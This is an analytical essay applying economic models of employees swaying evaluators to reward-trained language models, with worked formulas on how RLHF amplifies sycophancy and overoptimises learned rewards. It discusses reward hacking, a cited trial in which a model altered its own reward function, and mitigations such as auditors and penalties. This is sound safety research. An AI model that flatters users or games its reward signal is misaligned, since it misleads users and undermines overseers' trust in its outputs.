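When graduates knew which supervisor would evaluate them, that supervisor rated them 0.31 points (0.24 standard deviations) higher on a seven-point scale than the other supervisor did. When they didn't know, the two supervisors' ratings did not differ significantly. Not knowing also seems to have improved their work. Colleagues, whose opinion had no bearing on promotion, rated graduates who didn't know 0.22 points higher than those who did, about the gap between graduates of four-year and three-year colleges. The supervisor who was not the evaluator also rated them 0.22 points higher, while the evaluator's rating hardly changed.

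Pay records are consistent with this. Some posts carry small bonuses for things supervisors can count, such as attendance and overtime. Graduates who didn't know who their evaluator was earned 2.3 per cent more than those who did. Among nurses the gap was 6.2 per cent, equivalent to almost six extra night shifts a month, but that estimate comes from only 193 nurses and is imprecise.

The experiment varied incentive strength. The permanent post was worth as much as before, but each supervisor now had only a 50% chance of deciding who got it, which halved the return to pleasing either one. Whether total persuasion should then fall depends on whether courting one supervisor makes it harder to court the other. If it doesn't, the influence-cost formula has a graduate make half as much effort with each supervisor as she would with a sole evaluator, so the total stays the same. In de Janvry and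 colleagues' own model, it does get harder, so the total falls and she has more time for work that both supervisors value. The graduates' better ratings from their colleagues favour this model. Further tests also gave no sign that graduates had simply begun courting both supervisors, or their colleagues.

It is less clear how much of the lost effort was persuasion, meaning effort that does not improve the work. Graduates who knew who would evaluate them reported that he assigned a larger share of their tasks, by 3 percentage points, and were 7 points more likely to say that he had assigned their most important task. They also reported more improvement in the areas he valued. De Janvry and colleagues call this productive influence, since the tasks are real work for the organisation. It looks more like the behaviour of the multitask model's teacher, who concentrates on what the test covers,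 than like flattery. Their evidence for flattery, such as making an evaluator's tea or collecting his children from school, is indirect. Graduates who did not know who would evaluate them were 3 percentage points less likely to call handling their supervisors the hardest part of the job.

Supervisors from the graduate's home county rated her 0.19 points higher than evaluators from elsewhere did, but only when she knew who her evaluator was. Favouritism should have appeared under both schemes, because the supervisor always knew where she came from. More likely, she found a supervisor from her home county easier to influence, which would mean a higher γ. However, shared gender and education made no such difference, and a single positive result among several comparisons deserves some caution.

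De Janvry and colleagues also checked whether knowing their role changed how evaluators behaved. Nobody had officially told them their role, and about two thirds of the supervisors paired with informed graduates said they learned of it only after giving their ratings. The gap in ratings was almost the same whether or not they knew.

### Agreeing with the manager in the laboratory

In *Ingratiation and Favoritism*, Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval studied conformity in an experiment with 500 students in Lyon. Participants first rated a painting, a piece of reggae, a carbon tax and the regularisation of illegal immigrants on a scale from 1 to 100. They then played twelve rounds, each in a new group of one manager and three workers. The workers saw the manager's rating of one topic and answered two general-knowledge questions. The manager, whose pay was fixed, could look at their scores and ratings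 before giving one worker 10 points and the other two 5 each. In the main version, workers could change their rating before the manager saw it. In a control version they could also change it, but chance decided who got the 10 points, so agreeing with the manager earned nothing.

When the manager decided, 57 per cent of workers who had disagreed with her moved closer to her rating, compared with 32 per cent when chance decided. Excluding those who moved further away, these workers closed an average of 42 per cent of the distance when the manager decided and 19 per cent when chance did. So much of the agreement had nothing to do with the reward. Some people may like to conform, or may have had no firm view of the painting.

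The comparison raises incentive strength from zero to a positive amount. The yes-man model predicts that workers will then switch suddenly to the rewarded report, which here means matching the manager's rating exactly. Only 11 per cent of the workers who had disagreed with the manager matched it, and more than a third didn't change their rating at all. The model with a cost of lying fits better, especially since workers who had called their opinion important to them changed their rating less often. But a worker may also have stopped short of the manager's rating because an identical one would look suspicious.

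Managers rewarded agreement, but less when they knew it might be false. In a third version, where workers couldn't change their ratings, having the rating closest to the manager's raised a worker's chance of the larger payoff by 22 percentage points. When workers could change their ratings, it raised the chance by 10 points. Having the best quiz score raised the chance by 32 points when ratings were fixed and 35 points when they weren't. The influence-cost model describes similar discounting, but in the model managers subtract a fixed amount from the signal, while these managers gave it less weight. Giving it less weight makes sense when only some workers shade their opinions. Many workers kept conforming to managers who discounted agreement, which also fits the model.

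Robin and colleagues also tested a fee of one point for changing an opinion by any amount. The share of workers who kept their opinions unchanged rose from 37 to 64 per cent. A comparison of first rounds showed no significant difference, but a regression on all rounds estimated that the fee reduced conformity by 30 percentage points. Since the larger payoff was 5 points more than the smaller, a worker interested only in points should have paid the fee only if changing his opinion raised his chance of winning by at least 20 percentage points. When chance decided the payoffs, the fee almost eliminated changes of opinion.

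In another change, all three workers answered the same four questions instead of two drawn separately for each, which made the quiz a better guide to ability. The score is a hard signal, so this tested verifiability. The influence-cost model predicts less persuasion in this case, but workers conformed just as much as before. This is probably because a worker's rating of reggae was never evidence of quiz ability, so better evidence of that ability did not make the rating less useful for persuasion. Managers on fixed pay also lost nothing by rewarding people they agreed with. An earlier version of the paper, Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2012), reported that the better quiz made managers reward scores more, but the later version found little effect.

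Tying the manager's pay to the group's total score raised the weight she gave to performance, by 18 percentage points for the best scorer. Workers still conformed as much, and she still rewarded agreement. The workers had already answered the questions when she chose the winner, so her choice couldn't affect her own pay. The incentive therefore probably worked by drawing her attention to the scores.

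### A button that inflates output

*On the Merit of Equal Pay* (Corgnet, Martin and colleagues, 2019) reports the experiment that most directly varies how far workers can manipulate an evaluation. In groups of four, 224 students at an American university spent two ten-minute periods adding up tables of 36 numbers or browsing the web. Each correct table earned the group 40 cents. Half the groups shared the money equally, and the other half divided it according to each member's recorded output. In half the groups under each pay rule, members also had a button that added 40 cents to their recorded output without adding anything to the group's money. Pressing it froze the screen for 30 seconds.

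Persuasion therefore took only time, and that time was visible. An average worker needed about a minute for a table, so the button raised her measured output twice as fast as work did. When pay followed recorded output, 93 per cent of workers pressed the button in a given period, and frozen screens took up 14 per cent of their time. With equal shares, 33 per cent pressed it, and frozen screens took up 2 per cent of the time. Groups with the button produced 29 per cent more under equal shares than under pay for recorded output, while groups without it produced more under pay for recorded output.

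Both comparisons support the multitask model's general prediction that stronger pay for a measure can lower production when effort can falsely raise that measure. But workers used the button less than the model's fixed-hours version implies. If nobody else in the group pressed the button, a frozen half minute earned an average worker about 30 cents at the others' expense, while half a minute of work earned her about 20. By a rough calculation, the button still paid better when everyone used it at the average rate, yet workers spent most of their time on other things. Some may have disliked cheating or cared about the group. Corgnet and colleagues found that more spiteful workers, who had been willing in an earlier test to give up money to leave others with less, used the button more.

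In a working paper with the same main title, Corgnet, Martin and colleagues (2015) added a manager to a similar experiment with 248 students. The manager received 40 per cent of what the group produced. She either divided the rest among three workers as she liked or had to give each 20 per cent. Workers could choose how much to exaggerate, and the manager could see their recorded output but not what they were doing.

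When the manager set pay, the button reduced production from $18.62 to $16.25 per period. It also weakened the link between recorded output and pay among managers who checked the records. A worker whose share of recorded output was one percentage point higher got 0.57 points more of the group's money without the button and about 0.25 points more with it. The multitask model predicts a change in this direction, because its principal rewards a measure less when workers can sway it. The managers made this change although they had no formula and could only guess who was cheating.

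Workers who exaggerated their output by the value of two tables or less got a share of the money almost 4 percentage points larger than their real output would explain. Those who exaggerated more gained nothing on average, perhaps because the manager didn't believe them. The manager also learned the group's true total at the end of each period and could therefore tell that somebody had exaggerated.

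Equal pay protected the group less clearly here than in the experiment without a manager. With the button available, production was higher under equal pay ($17.64) than under discretionary pay, but the difference was not statistically significant. Without the button, production had been higher under discretionary pay, and the change in the gap was significant.

Under equal pay, when pressing the button couldn't earn workers anything, 36 per cent of them still pressed it in a given period. All the models predict that nobody would. Curiosity could explain some of this, but the pressing didn't die out over the five periods. Corgnet and colleagues suggest that workers wanted to look good to the manager, which would mean that incentive strength stays above zero even without the money.

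### Predictions these experiments leave open

The experiments vary incentive strength more thoroughly than the other two conditions, but mostly by comparing two levels. That is enough to show that persuasion rises with the reward, but not whether it rises in proportion, levels off or jumps at a threshold. The peak in susceptibility is also untested because the button was either present or absent, although the managers' weaker pay is one of the two effects that should produce the peak.

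None of these experiments changed the precision of an evaluator's impression while holding everything else fixed, so they provide no direct evidence for the influence-cost model's least intuitive prediction, that a better interviewer attracts more persuasion. They also didn't vary how much an evaluator knew independently about the quality of the work. One experiment weakly tested verifiability, using a signal that people could sway but that contained no information about ability.

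Prendergast's yes-man model also remains largely untested. Robin and colleagues point out that employees in the model distort information that affects the firm's profit, whereas the ratings in Lyon concerned taste and politics. A closer test would give the worker real evidence about a quantity, give the manager a rough estimate of it, and vary the accuracy of that estimate. Comparing the worker's report with an honest estimate could then measure excess conformity directly.

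Some non-experimental evidence goes against the prediction that persuasion fades as an evaluator gets to know an employee. De Janvry and colleagues cite a study by Rasul and Rogger of public projects in Nigeria, which found that stronger incentives and monitoring were associated with fewer completed projects, especially among experienced officials. One explanation is that officials learn over time how to influence the people who judge them. The Chinese graduates were all in their first two years on the job, so the experiment on them can't show whether their efforts to please an evaluator would have faded or become more skilful.

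## What effort, cost and pay correspond to when a language model is trained on rewards

The three economic models apply to a language model only if something in its training plays the part of effort, cost and pay.

Suppose a user is fairly sure that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa, and the model can only agree with her or correct her. Before reinforcement learning, it agrees 20 per cent of the time. If training raises this to 40 per cent, the increase corresponds to persuasion effort, because the answers score higher without being any better. A shift of probability towards correct answers corresponds to productive effort.

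### The cost of leaving the starting model

Training maximises average reward minus a penalty. Liu and colleagues write the penalty as τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. With two answers, let p be the new probability of agreeing, p_0 the old one, and g the *reward gap*, here the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting. The best p satisfies

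g = τ·[log(p/(1 − p)) − log(p_0/(1 − p_0))].

This equation matches the analyst's condition c′(e) = b with the sides swapped. Its left side is the extra reward from putting slightly more probability on agreeing, and its right side is the extra penalty. If β = 1/τ is the training pressure, training raises the log-odds of agreeing by β·g. (Many machine-learning papers use β for the penalty weight, so a larger β there means weaker training.) When g and β are both 1, agreement rises from 20 to 40 per cent. Doubling β takes it to 65 per cent. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove general theorems about when training raises agreement.

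The analyst incurs a cost for any persuasion, whereas the language model is penalized for departing from its behavior before training on rewards. A starting model that already agrees with most false claims is therefore penalized for stopping but not for continuing. The penalty resembles the cost of lying in the yes-man model only if the starting model was honest. It also helps preserve good habits that the reward doesn't measure, much as the teacher in the multitask model taught some reasoning without being paid for it.

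A higher cost should reduce both kinds of effort. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They tested whether models keep a correct answer when the user disagrees. An eight-billion-parameter Llama model gave in 34.1 per cent of the time before reinforcement learning, 67.6 per cent after standard training, and 53.8 per cent after training with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Its helpfulness scores were 44.8, 79.2 and 70.1 respectively. The penalty therefore removed about two fifths of the rise in sycophancy and about a quarter of the gain in helpfulness.

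How much the two efforts compete depends on the kind of persuasion. An answer can't both endorse and correct the claim about Zuma, so making one more likely makes the other less likely. A compliment can accompany either answer. If compliments and accuracy are unrelated in the starting model and the reward adds a separate bonus for each, the penalised optimum changes their odds separately. This corresponds to the multitask model with δ = 0, so a larger reward for accuracy, such as the one provided by training with verifiable rewards, would reduce agreement with false claims without affecting compliments. Compliments and accuracy can still compete somewhat because a model has a limited number of parameters and an answer has limited length.

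### Three ways to strengthen the incentive

Doubling every reward has the same effect on the best policy as halving τ, so only the ratio of the two matters. But many training runs stop long before they reach that policy. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) set the penalty weight to one ten-thousandth and trained for 6,000 steps. At that weight, a reward gap of 1 would eventually put practically all the probability on the higher-scoring answer. How close the policy gets to that point depends largely on how long training lasts.

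The number of steps is an awkward measure of incentive strength, though. In the simplest policy, with a single adjustable log-odds, each step raises the log-odds in proportion to g·p·(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model agrees. For a given g, the increase is about sixteen times as large when p is 20 per cent as when it is 1 per cent. A rare behaviour therefore spreads slowly at first and then quickly, which can look like a threshold in the incentive even though the reward never changed. The effect of a given number of steps also varies between runs. *SimHack* (2026) shows that a policy that hacks more often before training can take longer to reach the point where hacking dominates, and that the same starting policy reaches it at very different times under different training recipes.

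Developers can also leave the policy unchanged, sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. If agreeing always scores higher, the chance that the chosen answer agrees is 1 − 0.8ⁿ for n samples, or 59 per cent with four and 97 per cent with sixteen. Only the sign of the reward gap matters here, not its size, much as the first euro of bonus was enough to make the analyst slant her report. Whether agreement responds gradually or suddenly to "stronger incentives" therefore depends partly on which of the three a researcher varies.

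### The user's view as a hint

In the yes-man model, the analyst picked up a hint of her manager's opinion over lunch. The user who mentions Zuma has stated her opinion outright, but agreeing with her does not by itself raise the language model's score. The score depends on what raters prefer, so her statement is a useful hint only to the extent that it predicts their preferences.

Suppose raters who share the user's view always prefer agreement and the others always prefer correction. If 60 per cent share it, a reward model fitted to their choices scores agreement higher than correction by log(60/40), about 0.41. With β at 1, training would then raise agreement from 20 to 27 per cent of responses. If 30 per cent share it, agreement scores 0.85 lower than correction, and training would reduce it from 20 to 10 per cent. Raters who don't share the view can also favour agreement, for instance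 because they find contradiction rude. If raters had no such reason to favour agreement, the yes-man model would predict no sycophancy.

As with the analyst, some deference is honest. A user's statement about her own symptoms or code is evidence, and giving it weight doesn't by itself make an answer sycophantic.

### Risk and noise

Training maximises average reward and has no counterpart to the analyst's dislike of risk. Random error that averages out to zero doesn't change which policy is best, although training may take longer to find it. The r·σ² term therefore drops out of the multitask formula for the best rate, 1/(1 + γ² + r·σ²). Without that term, noisy measurement is no longer a reason for weaker incentives, and the formula no longer implies that persuasion rises when a company sees less noise and resets the bonus. The γ² term doesn't depend on risk aversion, so a reward that persuasion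 can affect is still a reason to train gently.

Careless raters also weaken incentives. Liu and colleagues describe a standard model in which a rater's reliability multiplies the reward difference between two answers. Halving a rater's reliability reduces how often they pick an answer that is better by one point from 73 to 62 per cent. In a reward model fitted only to such raters, the gap between those answers would be half a point. If the penalty is unchanged, the policy then moves half as far in log-odds, both towards agreement and towards accuracy. This reduction is unintended, and rescaling the rewards to a standard spread cancels it.

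Some apparent noise is distortion. A reward model that overrates a particular answer does so every time, and the error becomes part of the reward used in training.

### No option to quit

The company had to pay the analyst enough to take the job, so her salary covered the hours she wasted on persuasion. Developers don't have to compensate a model. The closest equivalent to a salary would be adding the same amount to every reward, which doesn't change the policy because only differences between rewards affect it.

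Without that compensation, the multitask model no longer explains why persuasion peaks as the evaluator becomes easier to sway. Suppose a developer counts only the quality of the answers. Training pressure b brings productive effort worth b, and persuasion of γ·b does harm of (γ·b)²/2. The best pressure is then 1/γ², which leaves persuasion at 1/γ, so persuasion falls from 2 at γ = 0.5 to 1 at γ = 1 and 0.5 at γ = 2. If persuasion did no harm to the answers, the developer in this model would have no reason to limit the pressure. The peak may partly return if the developer also cares about drift from the starting model, for example because drift makes the writing worse.

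### An evaluator that does not adjust

A manager who expects flattery subtracts its expected effect when judging an employee, but in a standard training run the reward model is fixed before the policy starts to change, so it makes no such correction. This difference alone doesn't change how much persuasion the influence-cost model predicts, because employees in that model put the same effort into persuading a manager whether or not the manager expects it. However, the prediction that the evaluator's estimate stays right on average no longer holds. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that when a policy is trained against a fixed reward model, the learned reward almost always goes up, while quality as humans would judge it improves for a time and then often declines.

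The manager's subtraction was also the same whatever the analyst did, and subtracting a constant from every score would not affect training. A deduction that depends on the answer works differently, because it lowers the susceptibility γ. *IR³* (2026) proposes estimating how much of the reward comes from hacking and subtracting that part. Beigi and colleagues multiply the reward by the estimate of a second network, the auditor, that the answer is genuine. With the auditor, the Llama model gave in to users 36.4 per cent of the time, close to where it started, and kept nearly all of its gain in helpfulness. The auditor was trained partly on preferred answers that the researchers had validated against ground truth, so some of the improvement probably came from better verification.

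*Cooper* (2025) goes further by updating the reward model while the policy is training, and reports that this is effective against reward hacking. Keeping the evaluator fixed is therefore a common practice that developers can change.

### Retraining as delayed discounting

More often, developers adjust between runs by collecting new comparisons of the latest policy's answers, refitting the reward model and training again. The evaluator then learns about persuasion only after a round of training has produced it, whereas the manager in the influence-cost model anticipates it.

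Wolf and colleagues studied four such rounds with a small policy of 410 million parameters. A much larger reward model replaced human raters, so they could compare the learned reward with the one it was meant to imitate. The gap narrowed with each round, but improvement slowed after three rounds and a small gap remained after four. Training the learned reward on comparisons from all rounds worked better than using only the newest ones.

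Where each round began also mattered, and policies that went back to the starting model did best. Those that continued from the previous policy could not recover once they had overfitted to a flawed reward, even after the reward model improved. A policy can therefore keep using a trick that no longer earns reward, whereas the analyst would drop it as soon as her manager saw through it.

In Beigi and colleagues' comparison, refitting the reward model to examples of exploitation reduced the Llama model's sycophancy to 43.1 per cent. This removed almost three quarters of the increase from standard training, but the auditor removed more.

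Retraining makes the reward model better at predicting what raters prefer, but it doesn't correct the raters' own factual mistakes. Wolf and colleagues' simulation left out such mistakes, because its stand-in raters were right by definition. If real raters prefer agreement with false claims, fresh comparisons will teach the reward model that preference more accurately. A manager who discounts for flattery knows that it works on him, but ordinary retraining doesn't supply that knowledge.

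### Does a trained model seek reward?

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that a trained system need not plan how to get reward in the way the analyst plans how to please her manager. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to the reward, and these need not include any thought of reward. A robot that gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin may come to pursue tidy rooms. Training selects for high reward, but it selects equally for everything that reliably goes with high reward. Turner notes that evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing creatures that aim at it.

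In the discussion below the essay, Paul Christiano disagrees. He expects that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world would do better by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, and that training would therefore usually favour the reward-seeking policy over time.

In a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner separates finding an unintended way to meet a specification, which models often do, from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already have the concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins. One reader replies that recent models such as OpenAI's o3 seem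 to pursue "solving the task" in a sense that is closer to the reward than to what people intended.

Economists often answer objections of this type with Milton Friedman's argument that a model has to predict behaviour, and that people or machines need only act *as if* they were solving its equations. This argument works well for the two-answer condition above, which describes the probabilities that training would reach but not their cause. For example, a habit of agreeing and a plan to please raters can both produce agreement 40 per cent of the time.

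The analyst and the model differ when circumstances change after training. If the company abolishes her bonus, the analyst can stop flattering her manager the next day. A model trained into the habit of agreeing with users will keep doing so even when no rater is scoring it. The comparative statics therefore apply to comparisons between training runs. They don't predict how a finished model would respond to new information about its evaluator, unless that model actually seeks reward.

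### The multitask model with a fixed budget

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, rely on the same reply when they apply Holmström and Milgrom's model to AI. They start from four axioms. The quality of an answer has several dimensions, N in all. The evaluation captures only K of them, with K smaller than N. The agent's allocation of effort responds to the evaluation, and its resources are finite. (A fifth axiom concerns tools.)

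Effort e_i on dimension i produces quality g_i(e_i), with diminishing returns, and each unit of that quality is worth w_i to the developer. The agent acts as if it maximised the sum of these qualities within its budget, but with *effective weights* in place of the true ones:

λ·r_i + (1 − λ)·w_i for a dimension the evaluation covers
(1 − λ)·w_i for a dimension it misses.

Here r_i is the reward for dimension i, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives behaviour. The developer's aims, to the extent that the model has absorbed them, drive the rest.

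Wang and Huang propose estimating λ by comparing a model's behaviour with and without evaluation, but Turner's objection applies to this method. If training has left the model with a habit, it behaves the same way in both conditions, and the estimate is zero however much the rewards shaped that habit. Comparing the model before and after training would be safer. Wang and Huang also suggest testing whether the model's choices under different budgets are consistent with any single objective, which would at least check the "as if" assumption.

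Under Proposition 1, every dimension the evaluation misses gets less effort than it would under the true weights, which leaves the developer worse off. This holds if each dimension gets some effort, because missed dimensions have the lowest ratio of effective to true weight and so lose effort to the others when the budget is fixed. But if one evaluated quality matters so much that even the ideal allocation ignores the rest, the actual allocation can also be ideal. A teacher who neglects reasoning because tests don't measure it is an example of the proposition. It is about neglect and doesn't directly cover persuasion.

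### Testing the distortion index

For persuasion, Wang and Huang offer a *distortion index*, the effective weight divided by the true weight. They claim that when all dimensions have the same production function, an evaluated dimension with an index above 1 gets too much effort and one below 1 gets too little. They explain sycophancy as too much effort spent on satisfying the user.

The claim is false as stated. If quality on each of three equally valuable dimensions is the square root of the effort spent on it, and λ is 0.5, then effort on each dimension is proportional to the square of its effective weight.

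| Dimension | True weight | Reward | Index | Share of effort | Ideal share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 5 | 3 | 86% | 33% |
| Second | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 12% | 33% |
| Third | 1 | none | 0.5 | 2% | 33% |

The second dimension has an index above 1 but gets about a third of the effort it should, because the reward for the first is so large that it draws effort away from everything else. With the other rewards unchanged, the second would need an index of about 2.15 to reach its ideal share. The opposite error can occur with rewards of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 5 and 1.2, where the first dimension has an index of 0.95 and gets 62 per cent of the effort. Wang and Huang prove that effort rises with the effective weight, but they don't compare that effort with the ideal.

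A weaker version holds, in which the dimension with the highest index always gets too much effort, provided every dimension gets some effort and the indices differ. By the same argument, the dimension with the lowest index gets too little. With square-root production, the index also correctly ranks dimensions by the ratio of actual to ideal effort. This version still explains sycophancy if user satisfaction has the highest index, but a developer who finds that tact has an index of 1.1 can't conclude that training will produce too much of it. Computing the index for pure persuasion, which has no true value, would require dividing by zero. Wang and Huang exclude that case by giving every dimension a positive weight, though any effort spent on pure persuasion would be too much.

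They consider it an advantage of AI that developers can calculate the index before deployment, because a reward model can be inspected in ways a manager can't. But a reward model scores text, so someone must still decide what counts as tact or accuracy and measure how the score changes with each.

Wang and Huang's result about tools doesn't establish their conclusion that hacking gets worse without bound. If each tool and each pair of tools adds a dimension of quality, ten tools bring 55 dimensions and twenty bring 210. An evaluation that covers five dimensions per tool then covers 50 of the 55 with ten tools, but only 100 of the 210 with twenty. The covered share falls, but the new dimensions may matter very little.

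The part of their work closest to persuasion effort is their conjecture that, below some level of capability, an agent would put all its resources into producing quality, whether or not that quality is evaluated. Above that level, the agent would spend some of its resources on making its output harder to evaluate. In their partial argument for this, they assume that the gain from such manipulation grows with capability while extra production brings less and less. They have not proved that the agent would switch only once as its capability grows.

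## How stronger training on a learned reward changes agreement with users

When the Zuma question had only two possible answers, training raised the log-odds of agreeing by β·g. Real prompts have many possible answers, and raters like some of the answers that agree with the user much more than others. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out how stronger training changes agreement in this general case. Its β is the training pressure defined earlier, the inverse of the usual penalty coefficient.

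### Reweighting the starting model

If training maximises the average reward minus the penalty, the best policy gives answer y to prompt x with probability

π_β(y | x) = π_0(y | x) · e^(β·r(x, y)) / Z,

where π_0 is the starting model's probability, r is the reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. With β at 1, an answer that scores one point more than another becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to it as before. With β at 2, it becomes 7.4 times as likely. In this idealised form, training never produces an answer that the starting model could not have given.

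Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects her. The agreement rate then changes by

Cov(A, e^(β·r)) / Z,

with the covariance taken over the starting model's answers. It is positive when agreeing answers tend to carry larger weights e^(β·r). Because A has only two values, the change also equals

p·(1 − p)·(M_1 − M_0) / Z,

where p is the starting rate of agreement, M_1 is the average weight of the agreeing answers and M_0 that of the correcting ones. For small β, each weight is close to 1 + β·r, and the change is roughly

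β·p·(1 − p)·(reward gap).

The sign of the reward gap therefore determines whether weak training raises or lowers agreement. The factor p·(1 − p) is largest when the starting model agrees half the time and is close to zero when the model almost always or almost never agrees.

Suppose the starting model agrees with the user 20 per cent of the time, and every answer that agrees scores 0.5 more than every answer that corrects the user. At β = 1, the approximation gives 28 per cent agreement and the exact formula gives 29 per cent. Under the exact formula, agreement reaches 65 per cent at β = 4 and 97 per cent at β = 10. When the score gap is constant and positive, agreement keeps rising with incentive strength, as the economic models predict.

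Shapira and colleagues write that a starting model with firm knowledge is effectively unaffected by this amplification, because p·(1 − p) is close to zero. This holds only when training is weak. If the model starts out agreeing 1 per cent of the time and the gap is still 0.5, agreement rises to only 1.6 per cent at β = 1, but to 7 per cent at β = 4 and 60 per cent at β = 10.

### Agreement can fall before it rises

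Under stronger training, agreement can change in the opposite direction from the one the average reward gap suggests, because the weights e^(β·r) increasingly favour the highest scores. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time and all its correcting answers score 1. Nine tenths of its agreeing answers are clumsy and score 0, while the other tenth score 3 because they are very warm and well written. The agreeing answers average 0.3, so the reward gap is −0.7.

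| Training pressure, β | M_1 (agreeing) | M_0 (correcting) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 45% |
| 1 | 2.91 | 2.72 | 52% |
| 2 | 41.2 | 7.4 | 85% |

Agreement is lowest at a β of about 0.5 and rises back above its starting level at about 0.93. At β = 2, the warm, well-written agreeing answers make up 83 per cent of the model's output, up from 5 per cent at the start. A developer who tested for sycophancy after light training would have seen an improvement and might have trained harder because of it.

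Shapira and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a few answers that correct the user score extremely well, and agreement rises and then falls as training gets stronger. The economic models have no such reversal when rewards are fixed, because each unit of persuasion changes the evaluation by the same amount.

Picking the highest-scoring of several samples produces a sharper reversal. In the example, the chosen answer agrees if at least one of n samples is worth 3, or if all n are clumsy agreement, which has a probability of

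1 − 0.95ⁿ + 0.45ⁿ.

Agreement falls from 50 per cent with one sample to 23 per cent with four, then rises to 56 per cent with 16 and 81 per cent with 32.

### How raters create the gap

The reward gap comes from comparisons in which a rater chooses between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the raters' choices follow the curve built into the reward model, the gap equals their average log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer.

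Agreeing answers can win most of these comparisons and still receive a lower average reward. Suppose raters choose nine tenths of the agreeing answers over a correction 60 per cent of the time, but choose the other tenth, which grovel, only 1 per cent of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54 per cent of comparisons, but their average reward is 0.09 lower than that of corrections, because near-certain rejections have large negative log-odds. The sign of this difference can also change when raters' choices don't fit the curve. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32 but the fitted reward favours correction by 0.07.

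This bias favours whatever the user thinks. The model can agree with two users on opposite sides of a dispute, so a developer can't remove the bias by collecting prompts from both sides.

The best-known evidence that raters have such a bias comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which found sycophancy in five leading assistants and then examined a set of human preference data from Anthropic. Shapira and colleagues report that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after Sharma and colleagues had controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

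If raters do this largely because they share the user's mistaken belief, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, since the rater and the user are then the same person. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings by independent people, but they don't test this. A test could have prompt writers and strangers rate the same pairs of answers. Even a clear difference wouldn't establish that shared belief was the cause, because being corrected is also more embarrassing for the person who made the mistake.

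### The gap in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how common positive gaps are by adding a user's doubtful guess, or an objection to an earlier answer, to factual questions. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and thinks the answer is yes. For each prompt, they told a language model to write 64 answers that support the user and 64 that are accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the answers.

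The agreeing answers had the higher average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The proportion was slightly higher when the user objected to an earlier answer, and similar for all three reward models. This figure is rough. Answers written under instructions to be supportive may sound more encouraging, and the reward models may have been scoring the tone. One prompt asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, so there is little for an answer to correct. Another prompt template has the user guessing correctly, so if those prompts are in the count, some of the agreeing answers deserved their higher average.

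The reward favoured correction on most prompts, which complicates the general claim that stronger training makes models more sycophantic. Suppose the gap is +0.5 on 35 per cent of prompts and −0.5 on the rest. The table shows one model that initially agrees with the user in 20 per cent of its answers to each prompt and another that initially agrees in 50 per cent.

| Training pressure, β | Prompts with a positive gap (start 20%) | Prompts with a negative gap (start 20%) | All prompts (start 20%) | All prompts (start 50%) |
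|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| 1 | 29% | 13% | 19% | 46% |
| 4 | 65% | 3% | 25% | 39% |
| 10 | 97% | 0.2% | 34% | 35% |

Very strong training pushes the model towards whichever kind of answer scores higher on each prompt, so overall agreement approaches 35 per cent from either starting point. As training gets stronger, the first model becomes slightly less sycophantic and then much more so, while the second becomes steadily less sycophantic. At β = 1 the first model's average agreement has hardly changed, although its behaviour has changed on every prompt.

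Shapira and colleagues also tested whether the sign of the gap predicts the direction of change. They split the prompts by sign, sampled answers to each prompt from a different language model, and kept the answer that the reward model scored highest. As the number of samples grew, agreement rose on the prompts with positive gaps and fell on the others. This result was likely from the start, since they used the same reward model to split the prompts and choose the answers. But it does show that a gap measured on answers written to instructions also holds for answers that another model gives without them. A separate comparison covered only one pair of models at one level of training pressure. The model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from.

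### Changing what the reward is made of

A developer can also raise agreement without training harder, by changing the weights of the signals that make up the reward. This appears to have happened in an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Shapira and colleagues cite an account in which OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

Suppose one signal scores corrections 0.5 higher than agreement, while a second, based on immediate approval, scores agreement 1 point higher. If the first signal has a weight of 0.8 and the second 0.2, the combined gap is −0.2, and training with β at 4 reduces agreement from 20 to 10 per cent. With equal weights, the gap is +0.25, and the same amount of training raises agreement from 20 to 40 per cent. The combined score favours agreement once the approval signal has more than a third of the weight. The analyst's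 company would get a similar result by shifting her bonus from audited sales to the manager's grade. A company's diagnosis of its own product is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, but this one describes a change that would matter according to the formula.

The remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt that contains a false belief. The smallest penalty that keeps agreement from rising is

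λ = (1/β)·log(M_1/M_0),

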